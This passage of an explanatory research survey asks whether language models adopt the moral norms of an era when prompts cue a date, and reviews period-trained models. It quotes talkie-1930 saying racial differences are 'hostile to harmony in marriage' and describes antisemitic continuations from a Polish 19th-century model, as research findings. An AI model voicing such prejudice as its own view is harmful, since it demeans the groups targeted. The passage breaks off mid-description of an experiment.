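# Do Language Models' Values Shift with the Date? Norms Tied to Eras Without Planted Triggers

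## What it means for a model's values to depend on the date

A large language model, the part of an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes the replies, is a program that has learned to continue text. It learned from last year's news sites and discussion boards, but also from digitised books and newspapers from a century ago or more. The people who wrote this text disagreed about who should vote, how to punish a child and whether a married woman should have a job, and majority opinion on such matters changed greatly over the decades. Since the writing of a period contains its norms as well as its dates and news, a model could in principle learn to associate the norms with the dates, and so give one moral answer to a prompt that appears to come from 1950 and another to a prompt that appears to come from 2026.

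Researchers can test whether a model's values depend on the date, but "the model's values changed" can describe several different events, some of them harmless. Distinguishing these events requires a few terms from model development.

### Where a model gets its text, its manner and its date

The first and largest stage of training a language model is *pretraining*. The model receives an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and repeatedly predicts the next token. After each error, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including the style of particular periods, and nobody writes opinions into it by hand at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century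 romantic English poetry to recognise a new poem in that style and write more of it. A large part of the question here is whether the model also picks up the opinions in the old text.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is not yet an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions in its training text often come one after another. *Post-training* then trains the model to answer. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. A common further stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and more training makes the kind they prefer likelier. The resulting model has a fairly steady manner and a set of rules about what to refuse and how to handle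 disputed questions, all of which reflect the preferences of people living now.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) puts the limit of that model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026, and Anthropic gives January 2025 for an older Claude model. Many questions, such as who is president, have answers that depend on the date. A model has no clock, so without help it can only infer the date from its training text.

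Companies therefore supply the date, usually in the *system prompt*, text that comes before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, but the published versions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a slot for the current date and time. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person in May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. Taken literally, the current date applies to the listener, while the speaker remains in May 2026. The instruction is about knowledge and does not mention norms.

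Many language models receive the current date in their prompts. OpenAI specifies a system message for its gpt-oss models with one line for the knowledge cutoff and one for the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that the software that formats messages for many recent open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face, also inserts a date, almost always today's. Leaving the system prompt empty does not always prevent this. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues did so with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *Dating the Model* (2026), the company's servers added the date anyway. The date can change a model's answers even to questions that have nothing to do with time.

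### One question in three forms

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model treats the idea that a wife should need her husband's consent to take a job. The researcher could put the matter to the same model in any of these ways:

- "What did most people in 1950 think about a wife taking a job without her husband's consent?"
- "It is 1950. Should a wife need her husband's consent to take a job? What do you think?"
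- A system prompt with the line "Today is 14 March 1950", and then a user who writes: "The bank has offered me a job and my husband is against it. How should I handle this?"

The question about most people in 1950 draws out the model's *depicted values*, its account of what people in some place and year believed. This answer should change with the year, just as a historian with modern opinions describes 1950 and 2020 differently without changing her own views. Depicted values can also be checked against outside evidence. *ChronoCulture* (2026), for example, asks models to predict survey answers, with and without a named year, and compares the predictions with the answers people gave that year. If a model gets 1950 wrong, it has described other people inaccurately, through poor history or perhaps caricature. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the danger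 of caricature for casual users who ask "what Victorians thought about" some social problem.

"What do you think?" asks for an *expressed stance*, the model's own answer about what is right, good or preferable. Survey data can't show whether that answer is correct, so the only useful comparison is between the model's answers to the same question under a 1950 date, a present-day date and no date. If the model rejects the consent rule when the prompt is dated 2026 but endorses it when the prompt is dated 1950, its own answer has changed, and historical knowledge does not explain the change.

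Two things make a model's answers hard to interpret. First, "It is 1950" is plainly false, and a model may treat it as an invitation to pretend. *Chronologic* asks for pretence openly by having a modern user request a reply in the manner of, say, an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Such a reply is a portrayal and belongs with depicted values, even though it is written in the first person. Second, developers impose rules on how models handle opinions. Anthropic instructs Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on currently contested political topics, and to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, separate from Claude's own view. If a researcher asks such a model to defend the husband's veto, a fluent defence is no evidence about the model's stance. If the model declines to give an opinion under every date, the researcher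 learns very little about whether its opinion would have shifted.

The request for advice avoids some of this. The woman with the job offer doesn't mention the year or ask for views on marriage, and she never sees the line containing the date. The reply shows a *disposition*, meaning what the model tends to do, such as refuse, comply or recommend an action, whatever answers it gives about its values. Under a 2026 date, a model might treat the job as her decision and help her talk to her husband about it. If the same model advises her to wait for his permission under the 1950 date, its conduct has shifted even though nothing in her request obviously invited it to play a role. Refusals can shift too. If an employer asks for a form with a space for the husband's signature, the model might draft it under one date and object under another. Hardly anyone will run an assistant dated 1950 by accident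 (a misconfigured clock can send 1 January 1970, as Zahran and colleagues note), so the distant date is mainly an extreme case for testing whether the date changes the model's behavior at all.

Only changes in expressed stance and disposition would be shifts in the model's own values. Here, a model's "own values" means a pattern in its answers and actions, with no claim that it holds convictions. A researcher who measures only stance or only disposition can't assume that the other matches. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models state their values and then write dialogue across 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue regularly failed to match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly beforehand. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the coherent preferences that models show when choosing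 between pairs of outcomes also affect their behaviour elsewhere, for instance whether the promise of a highly preferred outcome changes the quality of a model's output. They concluded that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences affect behaviour in other settings.

These experiments compare kinds of task rather than dates, but their lesson applies to dates too. A 1950 date might change the values a model professes without changing its advice, or the reverse. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that four models endorsed with the choices they made in concrete situations, and found that a minor change in the prompt's format often flipped the preferred choice. A date is also a minor change to a prompt, so an answer that flips when the date changes may have nothing to do with that year's norms. A convincing result has to show movement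 toward the opinions of that period.

### Era cues

An *era cue* is anything in a prompt that implies a time. The simplest is a stated date. A prompt can also mention an event ("now that the fighting in Korea has stopped"), use old spelling such as "to-day" and "shew", or describe a state of the world without naming a year, such as a family having a ration book or a bank refusing to open an account for a married woman unless her husband signs. Such a description can also imply a future, as in "Machines do most paid work now, and the government sends everyone a monthly income". The nearest text in a model's training data would be fiction, forecasts and political argument, so if this cue changed a model's answers, the norms would have to come from people who only imagined the period.

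Swapping one year for another in a system prompt alters a few tokens, but a whole letter in the prose of 1913 changes much more. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) observes, in connection with models that learn from historical text, that text from an earlier period differs from ours in vocabulary, style, social values and knowledge of the world all at once. If the letter refers to "a wife's proper duties" and the model's advice turns conservative, the period may have caused the change, or the model may have gone along with the writer's opinion, as it might with a modern user who holds the same view. A bare date gives a cleaner test, but it is a weaker and more artificial signal of an era than people's actual writing.

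This report covers dependence on cues about the date that arises from ordinary text without anyone intending it. A *planted trigger*, by contrast, is a date or other cue that someone deliberately trained a model to react to.

### When the facts change and the values stay put

Advice can change with the year because the means of reaching a goal have changed, even though the goal is the same. A parent who wants a teenager to be able to ring home would have said "take some coins for the phone box" in 1985 and would say "charge your phone" today. An assistant that gave the first advice under a 1985 date and the second under a 2026 date would be doing its job well.

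Some answers should change with the date even though they involve no values. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the boundaries of local units. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model in the comparison used only the old map in 80–100% of its answers about absorbed wards. Claude Opus 5.5 had done so only 6% of the time for the same wards under a plain system prompt. The stated date changed which facts the models used, which is not a change in values.

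Advice on moral questions can change with the date because the facts differ or because the model's values do. Until 1965 French law allowed a husband to oppose his wife's taking a job. An assistant that believed it was advising a woman in Lyon in 1950 could tell her to get his agreement first, only to save her a legal fight, while holding that the law was unjust. The recommendation alone would look the same as one based on the belief that wives should defer to their husbands. One remedy is to state in the prompt that the law lets her work without his signature, that the bank does not mind, and that the family would manage either way. If the model still advises her to defer when the date is 1950, changed facts are a much less likely explanation. Facts and values can never be fully separated, because other people's norms are facts that sensible advice takes into account. A warning that her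 in-laws will make trouble is information about 1950, but advice to stay at home because the in-laws are right would count as a shift in values.

### Two questions

The subject reduces to two questions. The first is whether an era cue changes a model's expressed stance or its disposition. To test this, a researcher keeps the model's weights fixed and varies only the prompt. The second is whether training on newer text changes them. Developers update a finished model by training it further on text from after its cutoff, generally because they want it to know recent facts, but the same documents also contain recent opinions. To test the effect of this training, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and compares the model before and after it.

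A model's values could shift with newer training text but not with the date in the prompt, or the reverse. A model might have a single blended outlook that stays the same whatever date the prompt gives but drifts each time its developers add another year of text. Or the new text might teach it how people argue in 2026 without changing its answers to a prompt dated 1950.

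## Why training on text from many years could tie norms to dates

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, but predicting well depends on guessing where a text comes from. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) points out that a model using only the last few words might continue a sentence with "three course menu" even though the story is set in a bar. The paper therefore treats every document as having a hidden context, such as a story's setting, that changes which words are likely to come next. The year of writing could be another such context, since authors in 1950 and 2020 would probably finish the sentence "A married woman who takes a job" differently.

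### Guessing the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed on a small scale that next-token training can produce such guesses. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A single author wrote each article. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it which type of author wrote each article.

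The encyclopedia contained contradictions, but the articles that the trained network produced looked like the work of individual authors. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. After five statements, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, which led it to produce A-type statements 89% of the time. He concluded that such a model has no beliefs of its own about the encyclopedia's subject matter, though it can write like an author who has them.

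If the A-type and B-type authors were writers of 1950 and 2020, the same network's opinions would depend on the apparent date. Real text is much messier than lists of statements from three equally common authors. Andreas does describe one experiment on ordinary writing, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted positive or negative ratings of films with 92% accuracy. Being pleased with a purchase is an attitude, but it is quite different from a moral norm.

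Language models might learn to associate a writer's values with the writer's other habits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, including traits, values and style. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them helps a model predict the speaker's text. A writer who spells "to-day" with a hyphen and quotes prices in shillings is also more likely to hold certain views on marriage, so the spelling gives a model some evidence of those views.

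### The mixture formula

The idea fits in one line:

P(answer | question, date) = Σₑ P(e | question, date) × P(answer | question, e)

Here *e* is the era in which a text was written, and the sum runs over all eras. The term P(e | question, date) is the weight the model gives to an era, given the prompt. The term P(answer | question, e) is how often writers of that era would give the answer. The model's answer is then a weighted average over eras, and a date affects it to the extent that it shifts the weights.

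Suppose that 80% of 1950s writers approve of some practice but only 30% of later writers do, and that 1% of undated text comes from the 1950s and the rest from later. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Prompt | Weight on the 1950s | Calculation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 1% | 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 30% | 30.5% |
| Bare mention of 1950 | 5% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% | 32.5% |
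| 1950 newspaper dateline | 60% | 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 30% | 60% |

The last two rows use the same year, but one cue moves approval by two points and the other by almost thirty. This is because most text that mentions 1950 was written later, by historians, obituary writers and people tracing their grandparents. A dateline such as "LONDON, March 14, 1950" appears mostly on news reports from that day, although some later reprints and novels contain one too. By Bayes' rule, a cue has to be about five times as common in 1950s text as in later text to move the weight on the 1950s from 1% to 5%, and about 150 times as common to move it to 60%. So the form of an era cue should matter more than the year it names, and a letter in convincing period prose with no year could move a model further than the sentence "It is 1950".

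By the same reasoning, the line "Today is 14 March 1950" in a system prompt may be a poor cue for 1950. Lines like it, placed above a request to an assistant, are common in text written since chatbots appeared and almost absent from text written in 1950, so the layout points to the 2020s despite the date. The question is also evidence of the era, which is why the weights in the formula depend on it. "Should a wife need her husband's consent to take a job?" is an old-fashioned question and may tilt a model toward older text even without a date.

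A model could learn the norms of the 1950s even if only 1% of its training text comes from that decade, because recognising the period helps it predict much more than opinions. With the invented numbers, a model that recognises a 1950s text and predicts approval 80% of the time reduces its prediction error by about 0.75 bits (the usual unit) per opinion, compared with a model that always predicts 30.5%. Averaged over all the training text, that reduction is tiny. But recognising the period also improves predictions of spelling, prices, ministers' names and sentence length, on every line of the document. Once a model has learned to tell periods apart for these reasons, learning their norms takes little extra.

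The formula also implicitly assumes that the date affects the answer only through the era of writing. But if a novelist in 2015 heads a chapter "March 1950", her characters may well defend the husband's veto, perhaps more crudely than anyone did in 1950. A model that has learned from her novel could produce 1950s opinions without giving any weight to 1950s writers.

### Writing from a period and writing about it

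A model can learn the norms of 1950 from a newspaper editorial of that year or from a history textbook's chapter on it, but it learns them differently. The editorial may never state the norm. It might discuss the shortage of typists and assume that wives will leave their jobs, and a model that learns to continue the text learns to make the same assumption. The textbook states that many people in 1950 expected wives to stay at home, usually in a tone that makes clear the author does not, so the model learns the norm as a fact about other people.

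Sentences that mention both a year and a norm are mostly retrospective, so the most explicit evidence linking "1950" to "wives should defer" comes from writers who disagree with that norm. This complicates any simple account in which old dates lead a model to express old norms. Retrospective writers also focus on how the past differed from the present, and seldom record that in 1950, as now, most parents were fond of their children. A model that learned about the period mainly from them would be likely to exaggerate the differences.

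Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found signs of this retrospective position. They gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the year of publication in the system prompt, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the genuine books and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. The distance between the two sets of dates, where 0 means identical, was 0.310 when GPT-4o saw one period passage and 0.350 when it saw twenty, so more examples did not help. For a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, the distance was 0.006.

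In another part of the study, the researchers asked for answers as if from the period, and up to 20% of the replies, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Nobody in 1914 could have written that, because it depends on knowing what happened later. The disclaimers are in the present tense, but they describe 1914 from a later point of view.

GPT-4o is now old, and newer models imitate period style much better. *Chronologic*, by a team that includes the same three researchers, reports that when someone asks GPT-6 to write something from 1884, a model trained to judge dates usually places the result within four years of that date. The models still exaggerate whatever departs from present-day norms, as one would expect if they learned about the period from later accounts. They put "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and make female characters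 exaggeratedly pious.

*Chronologic* also includes a measurement closer to the weights in the formula. For models whose internals are public, it compares the probability of an authentic period answer with that of wrong or anachronistic alternatives, after a description of the period source. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing. Qwen 2.5 72B preferred the authentic answer in 10.8% of fill-in-the-blank questions. This is probably because the answers were long enough for style to determine which one the model preferred, and it assigned modern phrasing a higher probability even after a description of a nineteenth-century book. For that model, at least, the description shifted far too little weight away from the present.

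### How often text shows its date

Modern writers produced a large share of the training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and estimated that 92% of a sample dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older pages. The estimate relies on when the Internet Archive first recorded each page's address, and the Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses. Because this method dates the page rather than the writing, a 1950 editorial put online in 2015 would count as text from 2015.

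Other collections reach further back, but their documents are no easier to date. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that two collections of scholarly papers, S2ORC and peS2o, hold a non-negligible share of documents from before the internet. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) had to estimate publication dates for the old books in Project Gutenberg from information about the authors, the library's catalogue and a language model's guesses. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) counted mentions of the years 2000 to 2025 as a stand-in for the dates of web pages, because the scraped text did not include those dates. This is a reasonable shortcut for recent pages but would fail badly for 1950, for the reason given in the worked example.

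*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) measured how often news text names a year. About 3.9% of sentences in its news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mentioned the year the article appeared. So in news, about half of the sentences that name a recent year were published in that year. The other 96% of sentences name no recent year, and a model has to date them by other means, if it dates them at all.

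Training on text from many years could probably tie norms to dates to some degree, because text carries signs of when it was written. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared web text year by year and found that its wording and grammar changed steadily. By one measure, the drift over time within a single collection was about as large as the gap between two different collections in 2013. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) trained a system to predict which year between 2018 and 2021 a text belonged to, and it was right 76.56% of the time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that verb tense also gives a clue to the dates of the training data. If models can tell 2018 from 2021, they should easily tell 1913 from 2013. But none of this work measured norms, and much of the yearly drift may reflect changing topics.

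### Training with the date attached

Dhingra and colleagues tried making the date explicit by putting a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each training text. They described what happens without dates as *averaging*. A model that reads "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" in some undated articles and "for the Lakers" in others ends up with low confidence in either. They further trained T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018 in three ways. One version was trained on all the news without labels, one on all of it with labels, and the third was nine separate models, each trained on one year.

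The labelled model answered questions about changing facts slightly better than the others, scoring 29.6 on a 0–100 measure of overlap with the right answer, against 28.5 for the nine models and 28.1 for the unlabelled one. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, for example, the unlabelled model gave Theresa May, who was more prominent later in the training period, and the labelled model gave David Cameron. When the researchers added news from 2019, the unlabelled model's performance on earlier years declined, while the labelled model's declined very little as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture.

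Later projects used dates in other ways. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) used the sentence "Today is 18 January 2015.", which closely resembles the date line in a present-day system prompt. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) made the model predict a news article's date instead of supplying it. *TiMoE* (2025) built a model out of parts trained on text from different periods and switched off every part newer than the date of the question. It did about 3% better on time-sensitive questions than ordinary models of similar size that received the date in words.

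This work mostly concerns facts. *Keeping in Time* (2023) comes closest to studying attitudes. It used Dhingra and colleagues' year labels in a model that rates how positive a text is. For "I really do enjoy being single", the score was 0.503 with the label 2013, 0.510 with 2018 and 0.495 with 2023. The cut-off for "positive" was 0.5, so a drop of 0.015 between the 2018 and 2023 labels changed the classification to negative. An experimenter who recorded only the classifications would have reported this small change as a reversal.

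Experiments that label training text with its year show that a model can tie content to a year when the label is reliable. In these experiments, "year: 2014" always meant that the text came from 2014, not that it was about 2014. A year stated in ordinary pretraining text may instead be the text's subject, so the experiments give an upper bound on how strongly ordinary training might tie content to a stated year.

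*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on text without date labels. Meta's LLaMa2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers to questions about changing facts fitted 2019 best. Adding "as of year", the target year and a few examples to the prompt improved its answers for that year. Fine-tuning on answers from the target year helped more, although the training questions contained no dates. It improved accuracy for 2022 by up to 62%, and when the target was 2010, the model did up to 2.8 times as well on that year's answers as before. Further training can therefore reset a model's default era without naming one, and post-training may do the same with norms.

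### What post-training does to the link

Post-training rewards the same present-day way of responding whatever date the prompt gives. This should make the model draw less on older writers in anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant, and a date in the system prompt should lose most of its effect.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an account that fits this expectation in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant is a character from the 2020s, a 1950 date is information about the setting, not about the Assistant. The Assistant would then know that a 1950 bank will want the husband's signature, but would still think this absurd.

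But the same account also gives reason to doubt that the voice is fixed in time. If the Assistant is a character that the model infers from evidence, more evidence can change the inference. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer with archaic names for birds. The model then also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. It is unclear how general this effect is. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, found a broad nineteenth-century persona in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open model, and no significant effect in the small model Qwen3-8B. The experiment also changed the models' weights, which a date in a prompt does not do, and the number of states is a fact rather than a norm.

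Other evidence also suggests that the Assistant is continuous with the rest of what the model has learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining still changed the finished assistant's behaviour, and the paper concludes that post-training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training models on third-person stories about human characters gave the Assistant some of those characters' traits. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which emotional conversations made models drift away from their usual assistant character without further training. A long exchange in the prose of 1913 might do the same.

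The Assistant's values may also never have come from a single period. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the assistant inherits the values in those fragments. This mix of values could stay the same across dates and still include some attitudes that few people hold now.

### Four hypotheses

Four hypotheses follow from these arguments. Under *era selection*, an era cue makes the model answer with the norms of that era's writers. Under *reported history*, the model can describe old norms, which it learned largely from later accounts, but an era cue does not change its own stance. Under *fixed outlook*, the model has a composite outlook that an era cue hardly changes, even when someone asks it to describe the past. Under *date noise*, changing the date changes the output in scattered ways unrelated to that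 date's norms.

| Hypothesis | Depicted values | Expressed stance | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era selection | Move toward the period's opinions | Moves the same way | Advice and refusals move the same way |
| Reported history | Move toward the period's opinions, perhaps too far | Stays put | Stays put once the prompt fixes the facts |
| Fixed outlook | Hardly move, so the past resembles the model's own view | Stays put | Stays put |
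| Date noise | Change without a trend | Changes without a trend | Changes without a trend |

Distinguishing era selection, reported history and fixed outlook takes questions about what people thought in 1950, questions about the model's own opinion, and requests for advice. Era selection and reported history both predict a good description of what people thought, so the first kind of question can't separate them. Asking only for the model's opinion doesn't show whether it has a fixed outlook or is reporting history.

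Researchers need to test more dates and more topics to tell whether a model is adopting the norms of an era or just answering differently whenever the date changes. If its answers differ as much between 1950 and 1951 as between 1950 and 2026, a change in norms is unlikely to be the cause. The tests should include both topics on which older opinion was stricter and topics on which it was more lenient, such as smoking in offices. A model that becomes stricter under any old date would get smoking wrong, because it has learned a caricature of the past rather than the views of people who wrote then.

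A null result may also mean only that the experiment had too few samples. In the worked example, the bare mention of 1950 raises approval from 30.5% to 32.5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 8,500 sampled answers per condition, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting the effect of the newspaper dateline would take about 40 per condition. An experiment that changes one year in a system prompt and collects a few hundred replies could therefore miss era selection, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that the model's outlook is fixed.

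More than one of these hypotheses could be true. A base model might show era selection while the assistant made from it shows reported history. The same assistant might report history when the cue is a bare year but adopt the period's norms when the cue is three pages of Edwardian correspondence. It might hold a fixed outlook on topics where its developers trained it to follow a firm rule, and follow the era on small matters of etiquette that training didn't cover. Some date noise is likely in every case, since trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's choice.

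## Models trained only on text from one period

Era selection requires a model to learn a period's norms from that period's writing and to draw on them when a prompt points to that period. Researchers can test the learning separately by training a model only on old text and asking it moral questions. Such a *period model* has no later perspective on its own time, so the difference between the values it depicts and the stance it expresses nearly disappears. If a model trained on text up to 1930 condemns something that few people condemn now, it is unlikely to be play-acting.

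### From adapted models to models trained from scratch

In an early project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built models to stand in for people of past centuries, so that they could test methods for keeping AI systems in step with changing morals. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it English, and sorted it by century. For each of nine centuries, they continued pretraining two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text rather than training models from scratch. Because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so had all 18 resulting models, including the pair for the thirteenth century. The team then taught the models to follow instructions with conversations from modern datasets, using GPT-4 to select ones that conveyed no period and no moral preference.

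Qiu and colleagues measured the models' values by asking them 5,104 questions, drawn from moral dilemmas and from questionnaires on moral intuitions and worldviews, and condensing the answers into 19 scores. They acknowledge that the results suggest the models have a "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values. The project's clearest trends by century, such as religion peaking in the sixteenth century and falling sharply after the seventeenth, come from an analysis of the texts themselves. The books therefore contained trends that the models reproduced weakly at best. The modern text the models were first trained on and the modern instruction data added afterward probably both contributed to this.

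Most later projects trained models from scratch, because a model never trained on later text has nothing to unlearn. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie-1930 in April 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM and also describes Ranke-4B, the family of models from the History LLMs project, run by a team of economic historians. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) presents a Victorian model, *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents a counterpart in Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents one in classical Chinese.

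| Model | Training text | Dates of the text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 260 billion tokens of English | before 1931 | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | several cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| TimeCapsule | 16 billion words, mostly British | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese | before 1840 | 983 million |
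| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish | 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million |

Much of the testing of these models measures their knowledge. For example, the TypewriterLM team measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 are to the model, to check that surprise rises after the cutoff. There is less evidence about norms, and most of it comes from talkie, TimeCapsule and Wieszcz-XIX.

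### talkie's moral verdicts

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm offers talkie-1930 as a base model and in a version tuned for conversation. A modern counterpart, with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, allows controlled comparisons between old and new training text.

The most direct measurement of talkie's norms is in an appendix to a study of people, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). To get moral opinions that participants could try to predict, the researchers turned twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys, eight from Gallup and four from the American General Social Survey, into unfinished sentences. A 1936 Gallup question asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if she had a husband capable of supporting her. It became a statement about a wife who takes paid work although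 her husband earns enough for the household, with a blank for the verdict. Talkie filled in a one-word verdict and then, in a second request, gave a reason. The researchers sampled each item 25 times and generally kept a verdict on the side talkie took most often. They did the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics, which included contraception, the death penalty, sex before marriage and women in high political office. talkie called both spanking a misbehaving child and the death penalty for murder justifiable. It said interracial marriage was unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

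The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how much the two models differ in general, because the researchers chose contested topics. GPT-5.5 also commented on the question instead of taking a position in 94 of 300 initial attempts, and the researchers then allowed it only two possible verdicts. Still, a modern assistant would be unlikely to volunteer talkie's answer on interracial marriage.

The twelve items are good evidence that talkie's norms differ from today's, but weak evidence that they match what most people thought in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on the eight Gallup items with the majority answer in the earliest available poll for each, and five matched. Coin flips would do at least that well about 36% of the time. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969, after its cutoff, and the one on abortion asked about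 a specific case. Without that item, the agreement is five out of seven.

It is also somewhat unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. One appendix describes the study's talkie as instruction-tuned, but another states that the historical model has no instruction tuning and cannot follow instructions. This matters because the developers used modern models to tune the conversational version.

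### Empire in Victorian English and prejudice in Polish

Grigorian and Yaghoobian looked for norms in TimeCapsule's internal representation of words. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In TimeCapsule, "progress" and "dominion" have similar lists, which they interpret as a colonial outlook carried over from the model's sources. They also report that the association between "time" and "factory" is 2.1 times as strong in the Victorian model as in a modern one.

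These associations show that the vocabulary of empire and industry influenced the model, but they are poor evidence of approval. A pamphlet attacking the empire would also put "progress" near "dominion", and no one can tell from the distance between two words whether the model would say Britain should rule India.

When Kocur gave the two larger Polish models the period heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model used an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines later.

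A heading like that prompts the model to write about the topic, which the press of the time usually treated with hostility. The result shows that the models can produce antisemitic text, but not how often they do so unprompted. Kocur therefore ran a second test, in which the largest model wrote 2,577 continuations of neutral openings from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. A word list flagged 320 of the continuations (about 12.4%) as mentioning such a group. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged three to be prejudiced.

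Three out of 32 is 9%, but with so few texts the 95% interval is about 3% to 24%. Multiplied by the 12.4%, this interval suggests that between 0.4% and 3% of the neutral openings led to a prejudiced passage, by one reader's judgement. Automated judges didn't narrow this range, because they disagreed widely. When five present-day language models applied Kocur's written criterion to an earlier batch of 301 flagged texts, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

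Judging by the screen, the model mostly writes birth notices and local news, and repeats the prejudices of its sources when the subject comes up. The elicited sample alone would make it seem full of hatred. Someone opening a newspaper archive at random would probably find much the same mix. For testing whether values follow the corpus, how often a norm appears matters as much as its content, because a short test could miss a norm that surfaces only under the right heading.

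### What happened when people talked to talkie

In their main experiment, Yakura and colleagues tested whether a conversation with talkie would weaken people's impression that morals have declined. Psychologists have found that people tend to have this impression, although repeated surveys show little change in how people rate the morals of their own time. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie (121) or to GPT-5.5 as a control (119). Participants chatted with their model, tried to predict its verdicts and reasons on four of the twelve topics, with feedback after each attempt, and then chatted again. The median session took 22 minutes.

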